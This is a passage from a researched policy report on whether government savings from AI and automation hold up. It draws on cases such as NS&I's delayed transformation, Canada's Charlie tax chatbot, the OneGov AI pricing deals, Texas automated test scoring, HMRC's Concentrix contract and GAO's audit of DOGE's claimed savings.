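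Reversing staff cuts also takes money. In the worked example, rehiring 15 people costs £600,000 a year, which a manager whose budget has already fallen cannot find alone. HMRC added staff in 2015 and 2024 with help from the Treasury. Capita had to pay for most of its extra people itself because it had agreed a price for the work. If a department has kept the financial risk and the Treasury refuses to help, the manager can only let the backlog grow, restrict the service or rely more on the software.

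Hiring people back also takes time. If recruits need six months' training, as on the pension scheme, the 60 people in the worked example fall another 90 units behind during that time, and some of them have to stop work to train the recruits. Waiting for a new version of the software promised in three months can seem quicker, but a manager won't know whether it is until the three months are up.

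## Which costs do the projections leave out?

A business case usually deducts the supplier's price, because the price is in the bid. It is more likely to leave out the cost of work the department has to do itself, such as correcting its records, checking the system's answers and running the old service until the new one works. In the call centre example, the supplier charges £7 million over five years against a gross saving of £10 million, which leaves £3 million to cover all other costs.

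### Old records and old systems

Before an AI agent can tell a caller when a payment is due, engineers have to connect it to the payment system, and someone has to make sure the records are right. Departments may find errors in those records only once work has begun. The Canada.ca Experience Office (2025), a federal web team, tested a chatbot called AI Answers that draws on government web pages. Four departments helped check it, and each found problems in its own pages, such as outdated instructions for submitting forms. Correcting decades of pension records would cost much more than fixing a web page.

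New software can also clash with other changes, creating costs that a supplier could hardly have included in a bid. The National Audit Office found that HMRC now pays additional interest on most VAT repayments that it approves on time, because the dates of its automated repayments don't match the deadlines in its 2023 penalty reforms.

Contracts can also become more expensive after they are signed. In 2015 Canada's government agreed to pay at least C$50 million over ten years for a phone system for its tax call centres. By June 2025 amendments had raised the contract's value to C$190 million, according to the Auditor General of Canada's *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres*. The C$50 million was a minimum, so officials may have expected some of the increase.

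### Paying for the old service while building the new one

National Savings and Investments (NS&I), the UK government's savings bank, has relied on a single contractor to run most of its operations since 1999, currently the French IT company Atos. In 2020 NS&I began replacing this arrangement with five smaller contracts, hoping to cut running costs and let customers serve themselves online. It planned to finish by March 2024, when the Atos contract would end. The programme is ordinary digital modernisation rather than AI, but a department replacing an old service with AI would face the same kind of overlap between the old and new services.

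By March 2024 NS&I had spent £111 million and none of the new services was live, according to the National Audit Office's *National Savings & Investments’ Business Transformation Programme* (2025). NS&I had awarded only two of the five contracts as intended. It re-ran the competition for one, cancelled another after signing it, and abandoned the last because it could not agree terms with the bidder. It therefore had to keep its existing supplier, Atos, first for another year and then until March 2028. NS&I valued the longer extension at £530 million.

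NS&I estimates that the programme and its running costs will come to £3.0 billion between 2020-21 and 2030-31, £1.3 billion more than it expected in 2020. Only £440 million of the increase comes from delivering the programme. The other two-thirds comes from contract extensions and other running costs, so a forecast of delivery costs alone would have left out most of the increase. The auditors warn that these estimates are unaudited.

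Only part of the £530 million is waste, because NS&I would have had to pay somebody to do much of that work. The cost of the delay is the difference between what Atos charges and what the new suppliers would have charged, plus the cost of having new suppliers on contract before NS&I was ready for them. NS&I expects to pay £18.2 million to suppliers for delays it caused and for cancelling contracts. It also estimated in 2023 that one failed competition would add about £21.5 million.

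The programme's costs are likely to rise further. According to the Committee of Public Accounts' *NS&I's transformation programme* (2026), a draft plan from late 2025 had the work continuing past March 2028 and going over budget, and NS&I said it would look at extending the Atos contract, potentially to 2031. NS&I had spent £43 million on consultants, and its witnesses could not tell MPs how much the programme had cost so far. NS&I requested £397.3 million in day-to-day funding for 2026-27, 11% more than the year before, according to the Treasury Committee's *NS&I 2026-27 Main Estimates tables* (2026).

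NS&I began the programme because it expected the old arrangement to become unaffordable and needed to modernise its IT against cyber-attack. It had never run a programme like this, but its original timetable included no allowance for delay. Atos got into financial difficulty in late 2023, which also took up staff time.

### A chatbot at a dollar a question

Canada's tax authority, the Canada Revenue Agency (CRA), launched a chatbot called Charlie in February 2020. It had cost more than C$18 million by late 2025, according to documents given to Parliament and reported in *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot* (Nardi, 2025). Most of that went to staff and consultants, which a budget covering only software would have left out. Salaries accounted for C$13.67 million, excluding employee benefits, and IT consultants for C$3.21 million.

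People had asked Charlie over 18 million questions, at a cost of about C$1 each. When auditors asked it six questions, it answered two accurately. At that rate, each accurate answer cost about C$3. Other public AI tools answered five of the six accurately. Six questions are too few to rely on, and the agency at one point measured 70% accuracy in its own tests, which would lower the cost to about C$1.43 per accurate answer.

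The agency's employees did no better on some questions. When auditors made 167 test calls, agents accurately answered only 17% of general questions about individual tax and just over half of questions about benefits and business tax. The radio station CJME reported that Karen Hogan, the auditor general, called Charlie "a little more accurate" than an agent on personal taxes. If a business case deducts the cost of a chatbot's errors, it should deduct only the amount above what staff errors were already costing.

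Charlie may even have paid for itself. The auditors' calls took 17 minutes of an agent's time on average. If an agent costs C$40 an hour (an assumed figure), a call costs about C$11.50, so Charlie would have covered its cost if one question in 11 had replaced a call. But its wrong answers would also have caused some calls. In autumn 2025 the agency rehired or extended the contracts of over 1,200 call-centre employees, so it still needed people to answer the phone.

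In November 2025 the agency replaced Charlie's old software with generative AI, which scored about 90% in tests before release. The new version can draw on more than 18,000 web pages, up from 6,000, according to the Canada Revenue Agency's *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025). The agency says it would have to review every transcript to know exactly how many questions the new version has answered correctly.

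### Checking the answers

AI Answers did better, and its accuracy rose from 94% to 96.7% over three trials. The government knows this because it had experts evaluate about 30% of the 7,851 questions people asked.

Checking at that rate would be expensive in a full service. Suppose the call centre's system handles 625,000 queries a year, half the total, and an expert takes five minutes to check an answer. Checking 30% of them would take nearly ten full-time employees and cost about £390,000 a year, almost a third of the £1.2 million the centre saves each year after the supplier's annual charge. Checking 2% would cost £26,000 and may be enough to track average accuracy, but staff would see few of the rare mistakes. Software can do some of the checking, as it did for 174 of the 1,155 answers evaluated in the last Canadian trial.

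At 96.7% accuracy, the call centre's system would still give more than 20,000 wrong answers a year. Many would cost the department no more than a second call. Wrong decisions about money are much more expensive, as Michigan's $20 million settlement and the larger Robodebt settlements showed.

### Failure demand

John Seddon, a British management consultant, coined the term "failure demand" for calls about things an organisation has not done or has done wrong. He contrasted it with "value demand", the requests a service exists to meet. A manager who treats all calls alike will try to handle each one more cheaply. Seddon advises finding out why people are calling and removing the cause, such as late payments.

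Staff can measure failure demand by sampling calls and recording why each person rang. The result depends on the categories they use, and these can overlap. HMRC attributes 72% of its calls to failure demand and estimates that callers could have dealt with 66% of calls online. The two figures add up to 138%, so at least 38% of calls must fall into both groups. An analyst who forecast one saving from fixing HMRC's mistakes and another from moving calls online would count those calls twice.

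Another method is to follow people from one channel to the next. HMRC has started to record whether people who use some of its digital services phone afterwards, though it cannot tell whether the service fully answered their question. In its 2022 survey, 69% of individuals who had used both the phone and online services said they had phoned because they couldn't resolve their issue online. Computer Weekly reported that HMRC also did not fully know how far digital services affect demand elsewhere. Without that information, a department cannot deduct failure demand from a savings forecast.

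Human advisers create failure demand too. HMRC's checks found that advisers had not fully followed procedures in 34% of sampled calls and letters. As with errors, a business case should deduct only the cost of any increase in failure demand.

Suppose one in ten of the call centre's 625,000 automated queries comes back to a person, at £3.20 each. That would cost £200,000 a year, a sixth of the £1.2 million.

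### Other people's time

A department can also save money by making the public wait or do more of the work. In 2022-23, HMRC's callers spent 7 million hours waiting, more than the 4.7 million hours its advisers spent handling their calls.

Canada's tax agency cut its call-centre agents from 7,782 in 2022-23 to 4,547 two years later, and the share of callers who reached an agent within 15 minutes fell from 70% to 18%. About 10 million calls got through to an agent in 2024-25 after an average wait of 31 minutes, a total of more than 5 million hours of waiting. The agency had employed only 3,517 agents in 2019-20, so it was cutting from a peak.

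### Introductory prices and lock-in

A supplier may charge very little at first and more once staff depend on its product and the department is locked in.

In August 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for US federal agencies, began offering them AI tools almost free under its OneGov programme. It announced ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's assistant for large organisations, at $1 per agency (GSA, 2025), then added Google's Gemini at 47 cents (GSA, 2025). Anthropic's Claude was also available for $1. A business case based on these prices would have subtracted almost nothing from the projected savings for the cost of software.

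The offers were due to end in autumn 2026, and two of the three suppliers have since moved to charging for use.

| Product | First price | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | $1 per agency | Pay per use at 50% off, from October 2026 to the end of 2028 |
| Claude | $1 | Pay per use at 40% off, announced in October 2026 |
| Gemini | 47 cents per agency | Same price, extended twice, now to 28 February 2027 |

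OpenAI also waived a monthly fee of $15 per user, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028*. Google has not said what it will charge after February, and it declined to comment for Will's (2026) *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*.

Neither new agreement requires a minimum purchase, so an agency pays nothing once it stops using the tool. But the bill is hard to forecast. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text that the model reads or writes, and an analyst cited in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (Wilkinson, 2026) warns that a few heavy users can account for much of the cost. For example, an agency whose 10,000 staff each use $10 of tokens a month would pay $1.2 million a year. If 1,000 of them started running AI agents that use $200 of tokens a month each, the bill would rise to about $3.5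 million.

GSA says its AI agreements have saved about $1.4 billion by giving access to about 3.5 million employees. That is roughly $400 per employee, but GSA's announcement doesn't give a baseline. If GSA compared the offers with list prices, the $1.4 billion is largely a discount on tools that many agencies had not been buying, so it did not reduce their spending.

Jessica Tillipman, an expert on procurement law at George Washington University, argues that the deals create a "behavioral" lock-in because people build their work around a tool and find it a nuisance to switch. She expects agencies to lose bargaining power at renewal, according to FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026). GSA says agencies wanted to try the technology before committing to a lengthy purchase, which is a sensible use of a cheap offer. The first renewals are milder than Tillipman's warning might suggest,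 since both suppliers still give large discounts and agencies can choose between rival products. But a discount on list price gives limited protection if the supplier can raise that price or usage grows.

*The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI* (Dudley, 2026) compares these offers with Microsoft's free security upgrades of the early 2020s, which ProPublica, Dudley's newsroom, had examined in detail. After a series of cyber-attacks, Microsoft gave agencies its advanced security tools free for up to a year and sent consultants to install them. The tools were part of the G5 licence, which had a retail price nearly 60% higher than the G3 licence that many federal employees had. Former salespeople said that every Defense Department customer that accepted the offer went on to pay for G5.

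At those prices, an agency that had a free year and then paid for four would spend nearly 50% more over five years than if it had stayed on G3. Agencies could recover some of that by dropping competing products that G5 made redundant, as Microsoft's salespeople encouraged them to do. Microsoft said that agencies were free to use other suppliers and kept the upgrades because they worked well. The Defense Department's technology chief at the time said "we knew it worked". Agencies may have renewed because they were satisfied, because they were locked in, or both, and the renewals alone don't show which mattered more. Microsoft expected renewals, since one of its vice-presidents asked staff to forecast which customers would end up paying.

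### What a buyer can know at signature

The department can predict some of these costs when it signs the contract, but others depend on delays, how the public reacts or a price that nobody has agreed. The invented amounts below show how the costs could add up in the call centre.

| Cost | Over five years | Predictable at signature? |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting records and connecting systems | £300,000 | Mostly, if staff inspect a sample of records first |
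| Keeping the 50 staff for six months after the system starts | £1 million | Yes for a planned overlap, no for a delay |
| Checking 2% of answers | £130,000 | Yes, because the department chooses the rate |
| One automated query in ten coming back to a person | £1 million | No, but a trial can give a range |
| Annual charge rising by a quarter for the last two years | £400,000 | Only if the contract fixes the later price |
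| Appeals and compensation | No estimate | No |

None of these costs exceeds a third of the £3 million net saving, but together they reduce it to about £170,000, before counting any compensation. A cautious department would enter a range for the unpredictable costs, since leaving them blank treats them as zero.

### Missing benefits

Projections can also leave out benefits. In the first trial of AI Answers, 22% of people who gave feedback said they no longer needed to call or visit an office, and 52% said they had saved time searching and reading. These respondents may not be typical users, but some of this time saving is probably real.

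An analyst who counts the time callers lose should also count any time they save. If the call centre's system saves each of its 625,000 callers five minutes, the time saved is worth about £885,000 a year at the £17 an hour that British auditors used for HMRC. This gain would not appear in the department's budget.

Faster decisions can also save the department money because fewer people ring to ask about their case. HMRC's advisers spent an estimated 4.1 million hours on calls in 2023-24, and at least 13% of calls were from people seeking an update. If those calls took as long as the rest, halving them would free about 270,000 hours, the work of some 165 full-time advisers. Calls for updates are probably shorter than average, so the real gain would be smaller. A forecast that counted only the calls an AI agent could answer would leave out this saving.

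## Where have savings been achieved, and do stronger models change the odds?

One of the most carefully audited technology savings in British government came from buying less technology. The National Audit Office's *The impact of government's ICT savings initiatives* (2013) examined £354 million that the Cabinet Office said it had saved on information and communications technology (ICT) in 2011-12. The auditors checked whether each saving in a sample matched its paperwork, fell in the right year, allowed for the cost of achieving it, was measured against a reasonable alternative and resulted at least partly from the Cabinet Office's work. From this sample, they estimated that £316 million (89%) of the total passed. The main reason savings failed was a lack of clear evidence.

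About £145 million of the £354 million in savings came from requiring the minister for the Cabinet Office to approve any ICT business case above £5 million. The rest came from sharing networks between departments and from buying centrally. None of these measures required software to do a clerk's job, so departments did not have to cut posts to make the savings.

The £316 million is the difference between what central government spent and what it would otherwise have spent, so some of it is cost avoidance. The auditors expected 46% of it to recur every year, but another 21% came from stopping spending that departments could propose again later. The Cabinet Office also reported saving £348 million by renegotiating with large suppliers, but the auditors could not validate this because the data was too poor. They therefore confirmed 45% of the £702 million in total reported savings. The Cabinet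 Office left departments to deal with any harm to services.

Auditors repeatedly found smaller savings than the Cabinet Office had announced. They put the Government Digital Service's saving for 2013-14 at £91 million, below the original claim, according to The Register's *NAO slaps down Cabinet Office gov-IT savings claims AGAIN* (2014).

### Scoring school tests in Texas

Texas has cut the cost of marking school tests by automating most of the marking. In 2023 the state redesigned its main test, STAAR, to include six to seven times as many written answers. Since December 2023 a scoring engine has marked most of them. The state's education agency hired about 15,000 people to mark tests in 2023 and almost 10,000 fewer in 2024, and put the net saving at about $9.8 million, The Austin Chronicle reports.

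The agency trains the engine on 3,000 human-marked answers, and the engine then gives each new answer the score it predicts a person would give. People check about a quarter of the results and also mark answers that the engine flags as "low confidence", for instance because the wording is unfamiliar. If the engine's scores differ too much from human markers' scores, the agency says it pauses the work, reprograms the engine and has the affected answers rescored.

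The $9.8 million is the agency's own figure. The number of markers is also uncertain, because The Texas Tribune (2024) reported that it fell from about 6,000 to fewer than 2,000. Both versions imply a cut of about two-thirds and a saving of roughly $1,000 to $2,500 per marker, which is plausible for temporary work.

The agency also says that marking by hand would need four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*). That larger figure is cost avoidance, whereas the $9.8 million is a year-on-year figure and is probably cashable. But the redesigned test had already made marking more expensive, so Texas may be spending no less than it did on the old test.

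School districts can ask for a person to rescore an answer. Requests for reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. In 2026 the state raised more than 13,300 scores, about one for every five requests. At an assumed $10 each, that year's rescoring would cost about $645,000, or 7% of the $9.8 million saving. If requests tripled again, rescoring would cost about a fifth of the saving.

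These corrections do not show that the engine marks worse than people. The engine had given 58% of the scores that the state raised, and people had given the other 42%. If people mark only about a quarter of all answers, their scores were raised disproportionately often. That comparison is rough, because people mark the answers that are difficult for the engine, and districts choose which scores to challenge. Districts also have no reason to challenge a score that is too high, so their requests reveal only scores that are too low.

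A wrong score can also cause harm that doesn't appear in the agency's budget. Texas uses the results to rate schools, and it took over four districts with low scores between October 2025 and May 2026. Rescoring in December 2025 raised 38 schools' scores, moving some from an F to a D.

### Stopping bad payments

The US Treasury saves money by catching payments it should not make. It has used machine learning to screen about 40 million paper cheques for anomalies, and it warns the bank of a possible problem when the software finds one (Federal News Network, *Treasury giving agencies a fighting chance to prevent fraud*). An official said this had stopped more than $500 million of fraudulent payments, or about $12.50 per cheque screened. Software can examine a cheque for far less than that, and people need to look only at the ones it flags.

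The U.S. Treasury said AI helped it recover over $375 million in fiscal 2023 (*Treasury Announces Enhanced Fraud Detection Process Using AI Recovers $375M*), and it claimed $1 billion for fiscal 2024 (Government Executive, 2024). The recovered money is real, but not all of it is due to AI. The right baseline is what the Treasury would have recovered with its older methods, which it has not published alongside these claims. Cheque fraud had also risen by 385% nationwide since the pandemic, so recoveries could have grown even if detection had not improved. And because the Treasury reclaims the money from financial institutions, some of the loss shifts to banks.

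The Treasury's total of over $4 billion for fiscal 2024 covers all its work against fraud and improper payments, and machine learning on cheques accounts for only a quarter of it. GAO's *Combating Fraud* (2026) lists the $4 billion among its examples as a sum the Treasury "reported", which a reader could easily mistake for an audited figure. GAO also notes that a third of the 24 agencies it surveyed in 2023 did not regularly monitor or evaluate their work against fraud.

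A simpler check stops payments to people who have died. The Treasury reported saving $109 million in its first year of access to the Social Security Administration's full death records, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *AI-Based Tools Help Treasury Fight Fraud, GAO Report Says*. In fiscal 2026 it reported that $175 million in payments to dead people had been returned, and said it had verified $3.7 trillion of federal payments, according to *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026). The returned money equals about $47 for every million dollars verified. The check can still be worthwhile because comparing two lists costs very little.

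Preventing a bad payment is usually better than trying to recover it. GAO cites a British review that found preventing fraud returned around four times as much as enforcement afterwards. Prevention also does less harm when the software is wrong, provided someone checks quickly. If software flags a genuine cheque, a bank can inspect it and then clear it, whereas Michigan's unemployment agency treated its software's flags as proof of fraud.

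### What the successes have in common

Texas and the Treasury both had very many similar items to process, a rule that changed little from one item to the next, and a cheap way to check results. Neither had to dismiss permanent staff before the system worked. Texas tried the engine on its December exams and then hired fewer temporary markers the following spring. If the engine had failed, it could have hired more the year after.

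| System | What the software had to do | Checking a result | What happened to staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas test scoring | Match the scores people would give | A person rereads the answer | The state hired fewer temporary markers |
| Treasury cheque screening | Spot unusual cheques | The bank examines the cheque | The savings did not rely on cutting posts |
| Phoenix, Canada | Apply many pay rules, including late changes | A pay adviser traces the error | Departments cut 1,200 posts before launch |
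| Robodebt, Australia | Apply one unlawful rule | The recipient finds old payslips | Officers stopped investigating most cases |

Phoenix and Robodebt also handled huge numbers of cases, so high volume alone does not guarantee that automation saves money, because it multiplies whatever the system does, including its mistakes. The four conditions come from only a few cases, chosen after the results were known, so a department should use them as a checklist and not assume they always hold. The rule for cheques is also less stable than it looks, because fraudsters change their methods once banks start catching them.

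### Back office or front desk?

Bolton and Ainsley (2026) argue in *Government may need to rethink its search area* that UK departments will probably find savings in back-office work, and that automating contact with the public achieves less than departments expect. Both work for the consultancy Baringa. Its fuller version of the argument, *Is AI really the answer to government efficiency targets?*, ends by inviting readers to contact Bolton and Ainsley for help with AI.

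They reason that a standalone chatbot speeds up only one part of a service, while using AI to sort incoming cases, extract facts from documents and find the causes of complaints reduces the work at several stages. Their evidence is a survey of 1,000 consumers and more than 37,000 online reviews of AI customer service. Half of the consumers thought AI should only support employees, and 82% thought it essential or important to be able to speak to a human. These preferences do not show which use of AI costs less.

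Baringa also sells the kind of project it recommends. Its *Using AI to save hundreds of hours capacity per week* (2024) describes its work for a public complaints body, whose staff spent 31% of their capacity reviewing case files and extracting information. BCG, another consultancy, promotes a public-facing use at a US motor vehicle department that cut unanswered calls by 6% within two months. One firm counts staff hours and the other counts calls, so the examples don't show which use saves more money.

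There is a good argument for starting in the back office, where a caseworker can catch the software's mistakes before they affect anyone. A chatbot's mistakes go straight to the public and may return as failure demand. The savings in Texas and at the Treasury came from the back office, but so did the losses from Phoenix and Robodebt. Back-office savings can also be harder to turn into cash if they are scattered across many jobs, whereas a call centre can count its calls and work out how many people it needs if the number falls by a tenth.

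Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) note in *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* that there are few systematic studies of how chatbots affect public administration, and that researchers have looked more at usability and satisfaction than at economic results. They examined Portugal's official assistant, which draws on web pages about more than 2,300 public services and does not ask people to log in. It can explain how to apply for a pension, but it cannot tell people what has happened to their application because it does not know who they are. A department that wants fewer calls about late cases would need to connect its chatbot to its case records, which would blur the distinction between back office and front desk.

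### Faster work, modelled money

Gomes (2026), in *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector*, followed two back-office oversight units in the government of Brazil's Federal District. One handled disciplinary cases in the health department, and the other reviewed contracts and spending in the economic development department. Staff took a 20-hour course and used free versions of commercial AI tools to help draft documents, which people then reviewed. The study used the government's own case system records of how long each case took, instead of asking staff how many minutes they had saved.

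The average at the health unit fell by 18.2% in a year, from 17.9 days to 14.7. The average at the economic development unit halved, from 34 days to 17, while cases rose from 256 to 336 and technical reports from 66 to 122.

The study had no control group, and Gomes designed the method, taught the course and managed both units. He acknowledges that new management and reorganised workflows arrived at the same time as the AI, so the study cannot separate their effects. The health unit also processed fewer cases, 1,581 compared with 1,752. Because the office was working at its limit, this drop of about a tenth could have shortened the queue by more than a tenth without any new software. The second unit's result is harder to explain this way because its workload grew.

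Gomes estimates that the health unit gained enough capacity for 352 more cases, but he treats days saved as days of work. A case that waits in an inbox for three days uses no staff time, so shortening the wait does not necessarily free any. The unit did issue 214 advisory notices, up from 28. This suggests that staff had some extra time and used it for other work, which would be a non-cashable saving.

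The financial benefit is an estimate from a model. The economic development unit's reports covered matters worth $94.8 million. Gomes classified the reports' recommendations, judged that $43.7 million was at risk, and applied assumed probabilities to estimate how much the unit's advice might save. The estimates range from $1.1 million to $5.2 million, with a central estimate of $2.8 million. Managers can ignore the unit's recommendations, so the real figure depends on how many they followed. Gomes states clearly that these savings are not realised or audited, but a less careful official could quote the $94.8 million as the saving, which is about 34 times the central estimate.

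### Would better models have prevented the failures?

An AI vendor in 2026 can reasonably say that the failures in Texas, Indiana and Canada involved much weaker technology. Current models can read scanned forms and handwritten letters, answer complicated questions in conversation, write and test software, and carry out long tasks across several systems.

Those abilities would have removed some of the causes. Callers in Texas had long waits and often got wrong information. A voice agent can take thousands of calls at once and use the same guidance for all of them. Indiana fell behind when a recession brought in more applications, and software can handle a surge like that much sooner than a state can train new caseworkers. Canada's managers left functions out of Phoenix to stay within budget. AI now makes such functions much cheaper to build, so managers would have less reason to leave them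 out.

Other causes would have remained, at least in part.

| Cause of failure | What a 2026 model can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Software could not read documents or follow complex questions | Remove most of the problem | Information that nobody recorded |
| A weak baseline | Reconstruct part of it from old files and call recordings | Costs and times that nobody measured |
| A hidden backlog | Sort open cases by age and type within days | Getting access to the files before signing |
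| An unlawful rule | Point out that the rule looks wrong | Officials who go ahead anyway |
| A legal duty to have a person decide | Prepare the case for that person | The cost of employing them |
| Early staff cuts | Little, since managers decide when to cut | Nobody to do the work if the launch goes badly |

Capita's pension contract shows that a technical problem can also be a problem of access. A model could have sorted the open cases by age and type before the handover, but the files belonged to a service that MyCSP was still running, and Capita's software would have needed permission to read them.

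Robodebt's central fault was its rule of calculating debts from averaged income. A modern model would probably have flagged that averaging gives wrong answers, but the government ignored similar warnings from people. More capable software would have sent out the wrong debts just as fast if officials had set it to use averages.

Stronger models could encourage departments to cut staff too early, because they make trials more convincing. Baringa describes a familiar pattern in which a pilot succeeds because a small, motivated team makes up for inconsistent data and unclear responsibilities. The rollout then fails because other teams cannot do the same. Baringa does not name a department where this happened, but the explanation is plausible. If the model gets every sample case right, a manager has more reason to cut staff before launch, even though the sample may not include cases with missing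 records.

Invented probabilities can illustrate how much a better model might matter. Suppose a project saves money only if three conditions hold: the software can do the work, the department has sound records and a sound baseline, and managers keep enough staff until the system works. If each condition has a 50% chance of holding and they are independent, one project in eight saves money.

| Chance that the software can do the work | Chance of each of the other two | Chance that the project saves money |
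|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 13% |
| 95% | 50% | 24% |
| 50% | 80% | 32% |
| 95% | 80% | 61% |

The better model nearly doubles the success rate, but three projects in four still fail. It helps a department much more if the department has also dealt with its records and staffing. The three chances are unlikely to be independent in practice, since a good model can help clean up the records and may also tempt managers to cut early. Past failures remain useful evidence about how departments measure and manage savings, but they are a poor guide to how much work a 2026 system can do.

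Better models also change the baseline, because staff can use them without a large contract. Gomes's colleagues worked with free tools. Branco and colleagues built a rival to Portugal's assistant using small open models, which run on a single machine with about 48 gigabytes of graphics memory, and concluded that such models can match a commercial service on well-defined tasks. A supplier should therefore have to improve on what staff could do with cheap tools, as well as on what they do now. In the call centre example, the supplier offers to cut staff from 100 to 50. If cheap tools would let 85 people do the same work, the contract saves only 35 posts, and its net saving over five years is zero.

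## Can contracts and audits stop unsupported savings claims?

However good the software is, a supplier or a minister can still announce a saving that nobody can later find in the accounts. Governments have tried to prevent this with audits and with contract terms that decide who loses money when a saving fails to appear. Most of the documented attempts involved older technology, and some involved no automation, but a department buying AI in 2026 can use the same remedies.

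### Paying a share of the savings

Under payment by results, a supplier that saves nothing should earn nothing. HMRC tried this in May 2014, when it hired the outsourcing firm Concentrix to look for error and fraud in claims for tax credits, a benefit for low-income families. HMRC had estimated that it would need more than 1,000 extra staff to reach its target for reducing error and fraud. It agreed to pay Concentrix 3.9% of whatever the firm saved, or 6.9% if the savings were large enough.

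HMRC expected its contract with Concentrix to save £1.03 billion and cost £55 million to £75 million, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation into HMRC's contract with Concentrix* (2017). By the time the contract ended in November 2016, it had saved an estimated £193 million and cost £32.5 million. The fee fell proportionally much less than the savings, so HMRC paid 17p for each pound saved instead of the 5p to 7p it had expected.

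HMRC blamed the shortfall on a late start and on Concentrix handling too few cases, while Concentrix said there was less fraud and error to find. The figures mostly support HMRC's explanation. HMRC based its forecast on up to 1.5 million investigations a year, which works out at about £270 saved per case. Concentrix took on 948,000 cases in about two years and saved roughly £235 on each, before deducting the cost of the HMRC staff who had to finish its work.

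Concentrix compared HMRC's list of suspicious claims with other data, such as credit records that might reveal an undeclared partner. It then gave claimants 30 days to provide evidence, and could cut or stop their payments if the evidence was missing or unconvincing. It earned commission on the resulting savings, but nothing if a reviewer later overturned the decision. Concentrix also carried out the first round of reviews, so the rule that should have discouraged careless decisions also gave it a financial reason not to admit mistakes. A government advisory committee pointed out this conflict in July 2016.

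Reviewers reversed 35,000 of the 42,000 decisions that claimants challenged, which does not suggest that staff routinely refused to back down. Some claimants had sent new evidence, so not every reversal means Concentrix made a mistake. Still, the reversals amounted to almost a third of the 108,000 awards it had cut or stopped. Concentrix said people whose payments it restored had gone without them for six to eight weeks. HMRC paid £86,815 in compensation, or about £2.50 for each reversed decision.

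The incentive may have done more harm to phone service, because Concentrix earned no commission for answering calls from people whose payments had stopped. In one week of August 2016 it received 48,000 calls and left 19,000 unanswered. An IT failure and a large backlog also contributed. The Independent reported that MPs accused both organisations of setting "strike rates" for stopping tax credits.

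By September 2015, Concentrix had missed 138 of 242 monthly performance targets and was earning less than it had expected. It questioned whether to continue, and in October the two sides changed the contract. HMRC added penalties for slow service, which eventually cost Concentrix £0.7 million, but it also raised the commission to 11% of all savings. Concentrix received £23.1 million on gross savings of £223 million, when it would have received £8.7 million at the original rate of 3.9%. When the contract ended, HMRC also agreed not to recover £6.9 million it had paid for decisions that reviewers had overturned, although the contract had ruled out paying for them.

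HMRC had chosen payment by results to move the financial risk to its supplier, Concentrix. This partly worked, since Concentrix says it lost £20.5 million. But HMRC still needed the savings, which gave the unhappy supplier some bargaining power.

HMRC told MPs that saving £193 million for £32.5 million was a reasonable return, according to Public Finance's *PAC slams HMRC for 'catastrophic' tax credits contract* (2017). That is nearly £6 saved for every £1 paid. In October 2016, HMRC's chief executive had given a higher estimate of some £270 million, according to a UK Parliament transcript. By April 2017 HMRC accepted that payment by results was wrong for this type of service, WiredGov reported.

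An AI supplier that earned a share of the fraud it found would have the same incentive as Concentrix, and could write to many more people. A safer contract would have someone else review the supplier's decisions, and would pay commission only after the deadline for challenging them. Payment by results is also less dangerous when the savings do not come out of claimants' incomes. Procurement Magazine's *An 'Expensive Failure'* describes an outcome-based contract at the US agency that runs Medicare. The contract produced an AI tool for analysing purchases that reportedly saves about $3 million a month, though the article gives no baseline.

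### Checking claims against spending records

Auditors can check a claimed saving against spending records. In the US, GAO did this for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up in 2025 to cut federal spending. DOGE's "Wall of Receipts" listed $110 billion of savings. GAO's *DOGE Wall of Receipts* (2026) covers cancelled contracts, grants and leases, not AI, but auditors could use the same method on an AI contract.

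GAO looked for each of the 13,476 listed contracts in the government's procurement database. DOGE's page gave no contract number for more than a quarter of them, but GAO identified many of these from copies of the page it had saved earlier. It then checked the database for cancellations and found none recorded for 2,503 contracts, which had $27.4 billion of claimed savings, although some of the records were out of date.

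Next, GAO tried to reproduce the savings with DOGE's own formula, which takes the most an agency could spend on a contract and subtracts what it has already committed. GAO could reproduce only 27.5% of the $61 billion claimed on contracts. Finally, GAO interviewed officials and examined in detail 21 contracts on which DOGE had claimed savings of $7.5 billion. Agencies had released only $77.8 million of committed funds on these contracts, about 1% of the claim. The 21 contracts were not a representative sample, so the 1% figure can't be applied to the whole list.

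| Contract | Saving DOGE claimed | What GAO found |
|---|---|---|
| IT support for military hospitals and clinics | $1.76 billion | Nobody had cancelled or reduced it, so it saved nothing |
| Air Force base networks | $4 billion | The spending limit fell by $3.75 billion, but officials can raise it again |
| Financial system for a defence security agency | Over $28 million | The same contractor got a new $27.4 million contract to complete the work |
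| System for tracking epidemics | $6.5 million | The contract's value fell by about $2 million and work continues |
| Covid testing support | None | The agency released about $50 million |

DOGE marked the first contract for cancellation, then met the defence officials responsible and agreed not to cancel it. GAO found no evidence that DOGE corrected the $1.76 billion claim, according to Defense News (2026).

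A month later, GAO's *DHS Contracts* reached a similar conclusion about the Department of Homeland Security. The department said cancelling contracts could avoid $10.5 billion of costs, but it had released only $92 million. The $10.5 billion was the most the department could have spent, and it can buy many of the same services through other contracts.

For an AI contract that replaces staff, auditors would start with the payroll. Suppose the call centre's payroll falls by 50 posts, or £2 million a year, but its annual spending on agency workers rises by £1.2 million. After paying the supplier's annual charge of £800,000, the call centre has saved nothing. An auditor who checked only the payroll would miss this, just as someone who checked only the old defence contract would miss its $27.4 million replacement.

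GAO could check DOGE's savings because DOGE had published a list. Anyone could have added up the 264 leases on the page and found that they came to $53.5 million, not the $113 million total that DOGE displayed. If departments published the baseline, the formula and the posts behind each AI saving, outsiders could check those too. Departments would also have to keep old versions available. DOGE removed 415 leases from its page over six months, and GAO could track the changes only because it had been saving daily copies.

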